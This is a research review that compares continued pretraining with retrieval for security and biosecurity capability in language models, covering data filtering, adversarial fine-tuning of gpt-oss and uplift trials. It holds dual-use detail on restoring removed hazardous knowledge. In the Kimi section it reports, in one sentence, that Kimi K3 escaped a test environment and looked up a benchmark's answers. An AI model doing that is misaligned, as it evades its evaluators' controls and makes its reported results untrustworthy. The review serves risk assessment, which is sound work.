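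The adaptation was simple. Each vulnerability has a unique number, which embedding search handles badly. The researchers therefore combined it with keyword search in a weighted average,

score = α × keyword score + (1 − α) × embedding score,

where α sets how much the exact words count. They then added a full point to any passage containing the vulnerability number in the question. That last step was worth ten points, more than all the other improvements to the search combined.

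The benefit is smaller for questions about weaknesses because the model already answered most of them correctly. The improvement from 85.4% to 92.2% is only seven questions. Even the larger test is somewhat noisy. Borah and colleagues count one answer as an error even though it looks defensible. The model answered "false" to a statement about Firefox for iOS when the retrieved entry was about Focus, another browser from the same company.

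Cheng and colleagues tested retrieval on a larger scale, with ten language models and 1,860 questions. To answer them, a model must link entries in different catalogues, match passages in threat reports to catalogue entries, or combine several reports about the same attackers. Ordinary embedding search often failed because the sources describe the same thing in different words. For example, security companies give the same attackers different names, so a search for "Cozy Bear" can miss a report that calls the group "Nobelium".

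Search methods designed for each kind of question improved on ordinary retrieval by up to 35.2% for linking catalogue entries, 16.0% for matching reports to catalogues and 11.3% for combining reports. General improvements, either reranking the results or alternating between searching and reasoning, closed at most 5% of the gap between ordinary retrieval and the specialised methods. A test that gave a base model only ordinary embedding search could therefore considerably understate the value of retrieval.

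### Training when the text is already at hand

None of these papers appears to report scores for an adapted security model with a search tool. For Foundation-Sec, RedSage, MiST and CyberPal 2.0, they report closed-book scores for the general and adapted models, but no scores for the general model with retrieval. For Llama 3 8B, they report scores with and without retrieval. These results therefore can't be used to calculate how much continued pretraining adds when a model also has retrieval.

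Google's Sec-Gemini is a security version of Gemini with access to live threat intelligence. Kassianik and colleagues cite scores for it of 86.3% on CTIBench's knowledge test and 86.1% on weakness mapping. The largest CyberPal model, with 20 billion parameters and no search tool, scored 75.7% on knowledge and 87.4% on weakness mapping. Live access may explain Sec-Gemini's large lead on knowledge, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure. Sec-Gemini is also closed, and the cited scores do not separate the contribution of its search tools from that of the model.

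The true-or-false statements about vulnerabilities offer better indirect evidence. In their original form, the prompt includes the vulnerability's entry, so the test is open-book. The developers of the adapted models probably used that form. Suryanto and colleagues measured 82.9% for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. That is almost exactly what Borah and colleagues got from Llama 3 8B with the entry supplied, and far above the 59.2% they got without it. If the developers did use the open-book form, the adapted models' scores show what training adds when the right text is already in the prompt.

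| General model and its adapted version | General | Adapted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Foundation-Sec, raw | 83.7 | 84.4 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Foundation-Sec, chat | 82.9 | 82.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B and RedSage, raw | 75.1 | 87.2 | +12.2 |
| Qwen3 8B and RedSage, chat | 87.4 | 81.3 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3 8B and MiST, chat | 84.5 | 85.4 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B and MiST, chat | 88.8 | 88.7 | −0.1 |

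Four of the six differences are within a point of zero. The largest gain, for the raw version of RedSage, probably has little to do with security knowledge. Qwen3's chat version scored 87.4% without special security training, so the raw model's 75.1% suggests it had trouble with the question format. RedSage's chat version got about 28 fewer questions right than Qwen3's, despite its better closed-book scores on most other tests.

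These results suggest that continued pretraining adds little or nothing once a model has the relevant entry. However, the open-book questions were very easy, because the model was given a short entry that contained the answer. Weakness mapping for a new vulnerability would be a more demanding test, because the model would still have to use its own judgement after retrieving definitions and past cases. Training also gave its largest closed-book gains on weakness mapping.

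The closest parallel that combines both methods is a study of fault diagnosis in communication networks. In *LLM-Augmented Knowledge Base Construction For Root Cause Analysis* (2026), fine-tuned models with retrieval produced explanations closer to the reference answers than either fine-tuned models or retrieval alone. This supports the idea that each method can add to the other's benefit, but similarity to a reference text is a rough measure of accuracy, and diagnosing a network fault is a different task from answering questions about threats.

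### Long tasks and a field that changes daily

One argument for training is that security work is rarely a series of separate questions. Someone reviewing a large program has to notice that a line matters before they know to look anything up, and may have to combine facts about the programming language, the operating system and an earlier flaw. A model can use knowledge in its parameters at every step, whereas retrieval helps only if the system searches for the right thing at the right time. Quizzes cannot settle whether training is better for this kind of work. Suryanto and colleagues exclude capture-the-flag contests, in which a model works through a practice hacking exercise, and the MiST team acknowledges that it did not test long tasks or tool use.

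The results of *RealSec-bench* (2026) fit the argument. When language models wrote code for real software projects, retrieval made the code work more often but did not make it substantially more secure. However, the searches looked for relevant parts of the same project, not for security guidance. The results therefore show that more context doesn't automatically lead a model to write more secure code, but not whether security training or a search of security guidance would have done so.

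Yang, Li and colleagues tested more directly how well models combine knowledge, using 200 questions that each require several steps of reasoning about threats. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.5% and Foundation-Sec's chat version scored 36.4%, a difference of about six questions. Training the model to reason raised the score to 41.1%, but the general Llama 3.3 70B reached 50.7%. On this test, at least, a larger general model was much better at combining facts than a small one with more security knowledge. The test was closed-book, so it doesn't show how much retrieval would have helped either model.

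MiST's results give the argument somewhat better support. The team trained both Qwen3 and MiST on examples of vulnerable code and the repaired versions, then tested whether they could tell the two apart. MiST improved more at both model sizes. Continued pretraining may therefore make later training on a specific task more effective. Comparing question-answering scores would not measure this benefit.

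Garg, who works at the security company Averlon, accepts that retrieval is enough for most systems but recommends continued pretraining when the documents are full of irrelevant or false material, when organisations disagree about severity, or when thousands of similar decisions have to be consistent. Garg also argues that regular retraining is simpler and cheaper in the long run than keeping a search system up to date, which takes a lot of engineering. Garg presents these points as lessons from experience and gives no measurements.

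The maintenance argument is stronger when facts change often. Garg suggests retraining monthly or quarterly, but new vulnerabilities appear daily, and Cheng and colleagues argue that attackers' behaviour changes faster than any retraining schedule can follow. A search system can use a new entry as soon as someone adds it to the collection, and it can drop a withdrawn one. Hou and colleagues found that training is less reliable at replacing old facts, which is a serious weakness when an organisation has revised a severity score.

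False information is a harder case. Garg expects a few fake advisories to have little effect on a trained model because it learns from the whole collection, while a search may put one of them into the prompt. That is plausible if the fakes are rare. But an analyst can inspect a retrieved passage and remove it from the collection, which is not possible for a false claim stored in the model's parameters with no visible source.

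Facts about particular vulnerabilities change daily, which favours retrieval. Knowledge of how to classify a flaw, or which names refer to the same group of attackers, changes more slowly, and continued pretraining on it could still help a model that has a search tool. For example, an adapted model might know to search for "Nobelium" as well as "Cozy Bear". But Cheng and colleagues obtained large improvements by building such knowledge into the search, without retraining the model. A useful experiment would give those specialised search methods to both Qwen3 and one of its adapted versions, and test both models on vulnerabilities disclosed after they had finished training.

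## Open models trained without hazardous text

Most of the models in the medical and security studies had already learned much of the subject, which made it hard to tell what further training or retrieval could add. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a model that never learned the subject. They can train it on the missing text or put that text in its prompt, then measure how close each method brings its score to that of a matching model that learned the subject from the start.

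For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained open-weight models on data from which they had removed the biology behind the WMDP proxy questions. That biology is much closer to hazardous expertise than medical exams or vulnerability reports are.

### How the filtering worked

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from ordinary web pages. The last 50 billion included more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. They trained one model on all the text and the others on filtered versions.

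Both filters used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had picked out of research papers related to biological threats. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the last. The weak filter was just as strict in the first stage, but in the last stage a second program checked the flagged documents and kept those it classed as harmless, so the filter removed only 5.0%. The filtered models were trained on a little of the remaining text more than once so that all the models had the same amount of training.

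On a labelled test collection, the keyword list found about 98% of the relevant documents, so a few probably stayed in the training text. Roughly half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant, so filtering also removed some harmless biology. Across four general tests, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, the strongly filtered one 55.5% and the weakly filtered one 57.9%. A general loss of ability therefore can't explain the filtered models' lower scores on biological threats.

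### What a WMDP-Bio score measures

The main test was WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 biology questions in the WMDP benchmark. Many of these questions can be answered from the wording of the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three capable open models only the options, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly this way, almost a third of the test.

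O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions. One leaves out the 405 guessable questions, and the other hides the options on 1,076 questions. For the second, they measured the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. The scores below are percentages.

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
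|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| 1,076 with options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |

The strong filter lowered the score on the full test by 12.9 points, but more than half of that drop came from the guessable questions. On the other 868 questions, it lowered the score by 8.5 points. That is about 3.7 standard errors if the two scores are independent, so random variation is a very unlikely explanation. The filtered model still scored almost ten points above chance on these questions, perhaps because it had some knowledge or the answer options still contained clues. With the options hidden, both filtered models scored close to chance, which is better evidence that they lacked the knowledge.

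The test can also give only a rough estimate of how much of the gap a method closes, because the gap is only 8.5 points and its sampling error is about 2.3 points.

A filtered model's WMDP-Bio score can also rise after further training without the model recovering the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding deliberately false biology to the training text, and this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

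Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticises the questions, which often resemble a science quiz more than real laboratory tasks. It also describes the benchmark as largely saturated, with the best models already scoring near the maximum. The four open models compared in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* score between 78% and 86%. One of them is gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI also filtered out some hazardous biology. Even the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* is weak by comparison, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments.

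### Further training on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of research papers related to biological threats. They report that the filtered models still did poorly on the proxy questions after more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Those safeguards are designed to suppress knowledge a model has already learned, whereas the filtered models had to learn it for the first time.

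The training papers included some that the benchmark's developers had used to write the questions, so the models trained on text that contained some of the answers. This helped only to a limited extent, which fits the earlier experiments with film articles and news.

Training the filtered models in the same way on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change their scores. Further training therefore raises the scores only if the text is related to biology.

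It is less clear how much the models had recovered by the end. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that recovering the lost performance in the same experiment took up to 305 million tokens. On that reading, training on 305 million tokens undid the filter, rather than the filter withstanding it. Both descriptions could be true if the scores rose slowly and came close to the unfiltered model's only near the end. But even a full recovery would have returned the models to only about 53% on WMDP-Bio, far below the scores of open models that anyone can already download.

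Three hundred million tokens is also very little for continued pretraining. Foundation-Sec was trained on about 17 times as much security text, and MEDITRON on nearly 160 times as much medical text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their amount is not very large in absolute terms and that anyone who can do a little of this training could probably do much more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, and they note that such tests give only a lower bound on what a different attempt could achieve. The experiment is good evidence that a modest amount of training on papers restores a missing subject slowly, but weak evidence about continued pretraining on billions of tokens.

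### The same subject with the text supplied

O'Brien and colleagues made a new test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions to find out whether the filtered models could use text they had never learned from. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the questions from 1,000 abstracts in the same collection of papers. The questions were designed so that an expert could answer them unaided, while a non-expert would find them hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took the test closed-book and then open-book, with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

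The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when given the abstract. A model can evidently read a paragraph on a subject missing from its pretraining and pick out the right answer, using reading skills it learned from other text. The training papers and the abstracts came from the same collection, so this comparison mostly avoids a problem in the medical studies, where one method often had better text than the other.

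The experiment resembles a two-by-two comparison, with the filtered model as the base model and the unfiltered model as the one with extra training on the subject. The unfiltered model did clearly better on the closed-book WMDP-Bio questions. Its additional knowledge seems to have mattered much less when both models were given text containing the answer, as one would expect if stored knowledge and supplied text are substitutes.

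However, the test measures only reading, because the researchers supplied the right abstract. It doesn't cover writing search queries or judging the results, where knowledge from training seems most likely to help.

The questions were also easy by design. Each could be answered from a single abstract, so no model had to combine several papers, resolve a contradiction between them or judge whether one was wrong. A harder experiment would give the filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and ask questions that require several papers. If the unfiltered model still did better, the knowledge in its parameters would be adding something that retrieval did not supply.

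O'Brien and colleagues also argue that when a model can find hazardous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably gives limited uplift. Their test fits this argument, since its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The argument is weaker for someone who doesn't know what to search for or can't follow the papers, and only studies of people can measure how much a model helps them.

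Some safeguards applied after pretraining can make a model worse at using text it is given about a hazardous subject, though O'Brien and colleagues do not consider them unbreakable.

The ability to use unfamiliar text can be an advantage for a model that stays on its developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users, such as legitimate scientists. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because users choose what to put in the prompt.

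All of these results come from small text-only models without chat training. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies of language models with up to 5 billion parameters, in which filtering lowered performance on the missing subject more in larger models. The closed-book losses in *Deep Ignorance* might therefore be larger in a bigger model, but the largest open models have far more than 5 billion parameters.

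### Hacking material and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of around 3 trillion parameters announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

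The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still improved on K3 by almost 48 points, about five sixths of the other version's improvement. Most of the new skill therefore did not depend on the removed material.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to security content in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. The hacking ability that remained was probably largely general programming skill, which also helps with finding and exploiting flaws.

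That may explain why filtering did less here than it did in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. Specialist facts about biological threats fit that description, but the ability to understand and test code does not, and a developer could hardly remove it without making the model worse at programming.

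The two cases also differ in when the filtering took place. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, and the removal that Maier describes covers only the later stages of training. The released model therefore probably retains what K3 learned about security in its original pretraining. The 9.5 points measure only the effect of leaving security material out of the later training.

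Nobody appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro with and without retrieval. In Moonshot's test, the model received the program's source code and a short hint, so the 9.5-point loss may reflect less practice at using such information more than missing facts. A search tool might not make up the difference in that case, though it could if missing facts were the main problem.

Outside researchers could test the released model with a search tool, but they would also need the version trained with the hazardous text left in, which Moonshot did not release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an official British and American assessment, covers only the model's predecessor, K3. If the test allowed web access, researchers would also have to stop the model from looking up the solutions. Constantin reports that K3 escaped a test environment in August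 and searched online for a benchmark's answers.

The removal makes less difference to an attacker who can choose among open models. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than the released K3.1 Pro.

### Why protein models are different

Reading may be a much poorer substitute for training in models that work with biological sequences than in models that work with text. A protein language model trains on the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, roughly as a language model trains on text. It learns patterns shared by many proteins by filling in hidden parts of these chains. Developers of such models also filter their training data as a safeguard, mostly by leaving out data on viruses.

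Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering out these proteins made the models worse at tasks involving them while largely preserving performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Further training on the excluded data, however, restored the lost performance. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that further training of a DNA sequence model also recovered excluded knowledge in some cases.

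A search tool would probably not have the same effect. A language model can repeat a paper's measurements of a particular protein, but a protein model estimates the properties of sequences that nobody has measured, using patterns from millions of examples. Putting a few papers in a prompt does not supply those patterns. Maiwald and colleagues did not test retrieval, so this is an argument and not an experimental result, but it means that the open-book scores in *Deep Ignorance* should not reassure anyone about protein models. An assessor would have to measure the effect of further training on those models directly.

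## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

O'Brien and colleagues gave their small filtered models only a modest amount of further training. A well-funded attacker could do much more training, on a much larger model. OpenAI's researchers simulated such an attack on gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, before the company released it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, then compared it with models that were already available. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

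### Training a model to search and act

The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one substantially further. Wallace and colleagues trained the model for biology using reinforcement learning with a web browser, and for cybersecurity on capture-the-flag challenges with a terminal and a browser.

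Neither of these is continued pretraining. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model can already do some of the time, but it teaches little when every attempt fails, as in Hou and colleagues' work. A browser partly removes that obstacle, because a model that doesn't know a fact can look it up, answer correctly and be rewarded for the search. The biology training therefore probably improved gpt-oss's use of retrieval more than it added facts to the parameters. Wallace and colleagues did not try continued pretraining on biology or security text, so they had no model adapted that way to compare with the original.

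### In biology, browsing did much of the work

The training substantially raised gpt-oss's scores on many biology tests. The trained model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and lower than o3 on the other three. OpenAI concluded that the trained model fell short of "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

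Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browsing tool and the end of refusals. The end of refusals has little bearing on the choice between training and retrieval. The released model scored zero on one set of long-form questions because it declined to answer them, so part of the later improvement came from knowledge it already had. Browsing is a form of retrieval, so its contribution supports the view that a search tool supplies much of the knowledge a specialist model would have. But Wallace and colleagues make this attribution only briefly, in the section on security, and elsewhere they also credit greater ability in biology, so the specialist practice may have contributed too.

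Their tests may also understate what browsing is worth to a real user. In one, the model has to find an error introduced into a published laboratory procedure. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that might contain the original so that the model couldn't look up the answer, but someone doing the work could open the original page. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model scored below the median expert's 42% on this test.

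Another test used 52 procedures that biologists had carried out themselves and that were not online. All the models scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The trained gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models, but the original did too, so the extra training cannot explain that lead. Neither retrieval nor continued pretraining is likely to close the gap with experts on this or other tacit knowledge.

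The model card also gives scores with and without tools on two general tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search, and Humanity's Last Exam has harder questions from many fields. The scores are percentages at the highest reasoning setting.

| Model and condition | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no tools | 80.1 | 14.9 |
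| gpt-oss-120b, with tools | 80.9 | 19.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no tools | 71.5 | 10.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, with tools | 74.2 | 17.3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the smaller model with tools beat the larger one without them. Some of the smaller model's gain from tools may come from running code, since OpenAI trained both models to use Python as well as a browser. On GPQA Diamond, tools raised the smaller model's score by 2.7 points and the larger model's by less than one point, and the larger model kept most of its lead.

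### In security, browsing hardly helped

The security training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by no more than the margin of error and stayed about three points below o3's. Without hints, no model completed a full attack on any of the five simulated computer networks. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove.

The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in 4%. It is unclear whether the 4% is a share of all attempts, in which case browsing helped about one time in seven when the model used it, or only of attempts with browsing, in which case it helped in about 1% of all attempts. Wallace and colleagues had blocked pages containing solutions to the challenges, so the figures describe searches of general security material. Both percentages are approximate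 because a language model classified the attempts.

Browsing helped more in biology because many of the biology questions require information, and a model that lacks it can look for it. In a security challenge, the model usually has access to the relevant program or network and has to carry out a long series of steps. Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw were in execution. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, used tools incorrectly, or gave up on a promising approach and guessed. Reading more about security, whether through search or continued pretraining, would not fix these problems.

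Repeated attempts did help. Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)).

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in k attempts, and p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but if α is smaller, they tend to fail in the same way, so each extra attempt adds less. OpenAI estimates from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts might be practical on a copy of a program but would probably expose an attacker on a live system.

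In biology, by contrast, asking the model several times and taking its most common answer did not improve results. That would make sense if the model lacked a fact, since it would tend to make the same mistake each time. The two results are not fully comparable, however, because one successful attempt is enough to solve a security challenge, while voting works only if the right answer is the most common.

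### Two statements about continued pretraining

Although Wallace and colleagues did not try continued pretraining, they comment on it twice. The comments seem to point in opposite directions.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. It did not reduce the biology data in the same way for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. If the reduction had greatly weakened gpt-oss's biology knowledge, o4-mini should have done better on the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues trained both models not to refuse and found that gpt-oss scored about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They suggest that an attacker may therefore get no quick gains from pretraining gpt-oss further on biology text.

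However, OpenAI's researchers write in their list of limitations that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge of the world rather than from reasoning. If so, further pretraining, for instance on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might add capabilities that reinforcement learning could not.

Both statements could be true, because they concern different text. The comparison with o4-mini tests the effect of halving some biology datasets, while the limitation concerns hazardous documents that the filter removed. OpenAI took the filter from GPT-4o, an earlier model. If it also used the filter for o4-mini, neither model learned from those documents, and comparing the two cannot show how much the documents would have helped.

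Even for ordinary biology text, the comparison is weak evidence. A model trained on half of a dataset still learns most of what it would from the whole, because papers and textbooks repeat each other. In the EntiGraph experiment, each doubling of the synthetic text raised accuracy by about the same number of points. If something similar held here, halving the data would remove only the gain from one doubling. Suppose that gain is 1.5 points. Losing it would be hard to detect, since Wallace and colleagues report margins of error of several points on some tests. But an attacker who trained on enough text to increase the total tenfold would gain about five points. The 1.5-point figure is invented, and a pattern from one small collection may not hold for general pretraining. The example shows only that adding much more text could produce a useful gain even if halving it produced no visible loss.

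The two models also differ in general knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without browsing, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly and o4-mini 23.4%. On questions about people, the scores were 29.8% and 35.6%. OpenAI says this is expected because smaller models know less about the world. Given this gap, one might expect o4-mini to lead in biology even if both models had learned from the same amount of biology text. It had no clear lead, which suggests that the tests depend only partly on recalled facts, or that gpt-oss made up for missing knowledge in some other way. In either case, the comparison doesn't show what the missing text would have added.

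gpt-oss could have made up for missing knowledge by searching. OpenAI let both models browse when answering the long-form biology questions in the model card. If they could also browse in the data comparison, gpt-oss may have looked up facts that o4-mini had learned in training. The result would be evidence that retrieval can replace a moderate amount of biology text in pretraining, which is more useful for assessing risk than a closed-book result. It would not show whether a model with search gains from much more training.

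A better-controlled experiment would train copies of the same model on different amounts of biology text and test each with and without a browser. O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they used much smaller models and gave them the right abstract instead of having them search for it.

### DeepSeek R1 with a browser

For an outside comparison, OpenAI worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology. They ran four tests covering molecular biology, virology, work with dangerous human pathogens, and rare expert knowledge. On average, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3. It scored roughly 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, then a leading open-weight model, even when R1 had a browser, and it also beat R1 without a browser.

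This comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring what extra training adds over search alone. But gpt-oss and R1 are different models, so the gap also reflects their other differences. OpenAI acknowledges that the software connecting R1 to the web introduced some uncertainty. If it worked poorly, a better browser would have narrowed the gap. The gpt-oss training also included browsing practice, which R1 did not get. The 3–5 points are therefore a poor estimate of what continued pretraining would add to retrieval.

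OpenAI's internal comparisons gave gpt-oss a larger advantage. It could browse on the long-form biology questions, while R1 and two newer open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, could not, and none of those three had received the extra training. Still, at least one of them came close to the trained gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this setup understates what an attacker could do with the other models. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited. The comparison supports that conclusion for mid-2025, when an attacker had several similar open models to choose from. It does not show that the trained model was harmless, and Wallace and colleagues share the concern that small increases in risk can add up.

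### What the outside reviewers could examine

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before release. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It considers five of the urgent ones implemented, including one for biology training that more closely resembled the test on faulty procedures.

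OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can see that the trained model fell below several expert scores, but not how close it came to the threshold for High. That distance matters here because a gain of a few points from continued pretraining would be important only if the model was already near the threshold.

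The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which would have made it hard to propose a long run of continued pretraining. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example of a case this left out is a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model, perhaps with no harmful purpose, and then releases the new weights for anyone to download.

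The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before open release. It also recommends that developers consider the full range of models others might make from the one they publish, which would include the start-up's.

### Newer open models

The models that Wallace and colleagues compared are now more than a year old. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the American developer Reflection AI in November 2026, gives scores for 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, on updated versions of SecureBio's four tests. All the models answered without tools. The table shows the best score on each test as a percentage.

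| Test | Expert reference score | Best open model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33.0 | Kimi K3 | 59.3 |
| Rare expert knowledge | 14.0 | Kimi K3 | 47.9 |
| Virology, text only | 21.1 | GLM-5.2 | 56.4 |
| Human pathogens | 31.0 | Beam | 61.0 |

Even the lowest-scoring model on the human-pathogen test reached 48.3%, well above the expert reference. Open models have also come close to strong closed models on these subjects. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on molecular biology, 53.2% on rare expert knowledge and 64.7% on human pathogens in SecureBio's tests, though SecureBio used an earlier version of the pathogen test.

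The best open models still get about 40% or more of the questions wrong, so there is plenty of room to measure what search or training adds. The 2025 comparison with R1 included scores with a browser on these tests, but the Beam assessment does not. Browsing was available in one of Beam's computer-based biosecurity tasks, but most models relied mainly on the specialised software supplied for the task. Scores depended largely on the strategy each model used.

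*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) does test models with and without tools, on a biological design task. Tools raised the risk score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, by 0.21 and that of the closed Claude Fable 5 by 0.47. But these tools were programs that evaluate biological designs, so they gave the model feedback on its own proposals, which a literature search cannot do. The benefit also fell sharply when the software did not measure the property the model was trying to improve. Large gains from tools in biology are therefore not necessarily evidence about retrieval.

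In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), an informal test by a researcher, several models searched for papers and wrote reports on a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. A molecular biologist scored the best reports by the open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85% and one by the closed Claude Opus 5 at 75%. The test shows that current open models can do a useful literature search on a specialist topic. It cannot show how much the search contributed, because it had one question, one grader and no reports written without search.

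Casper and colleagues call for an experiment that *Deep Ignorance* did not include. It would give search tools to a model with knowledge of a subject and to one without it, and test both on complex real-world tasks. The researchers suspect the more knowledgeable model would search better, as human experts do, but they know of no direct test in large models.

In security, at least one newer open model has made progress where gpt-oss was weakest. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 published by NIST included a simulated 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A year earlier, gpt-oss had failed on all five of OpenAI's simpler networks unless it had hints.

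Specialist knowledge could be more valuable to a model that executes attacks better. When gpt-oss mismanaged its time or abandoned a good approach, it often failed before a missing fact could matter. A model that can work through a long attack is more likely to reach a point where it needs to know about an unfamiliar system. Browsing might then help in more than 4% of attempts, and continued pretraining might help too if the model would not otherwise know what to search for. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence about why gpt-oss failed, but much weaker evidence about what search or training would add to an open model today.

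## Studies comparing people with model access and internet access

Most studies of uplift give some people a language model and the internet, and others the internet alone. The internet group already has a form of retrieval, but its members have to search by hand and judge what is relevant. Any advantage for the model group therefore shows how much a model helps people who can already search the literature.

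These trials don't measure how much continued pretraining adds, but they are relevant to that question. If people with only the internet did as well as people with models, access to the facts would be most of what a person needs, and it would matter little whether a model also stored those facts in its parameters.

### Novices on difficult biology questions

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities recruited people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered 206 short questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer design and programming tasks. Each usually did one task under one condition. The time limit ranged from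 an hour and a half for most short questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

The model group could use leading closed models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. It could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, so it had agentic search as well as what the models had learned in training. The internet group had to avoid even the AI summaries in search engines.

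The novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The researchers describe them as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. The table gives average percentage scores for four of the tasks.

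| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| Work with human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| A biology programming task | 16.7 | 77.8 |
| Long design task, key paper supplied | 58.2 | 53.4 |

On the virology and pathogen questions, participants had to select every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Guessing seldom gives the correct answer to such questions, and searching by hand rarely did either.

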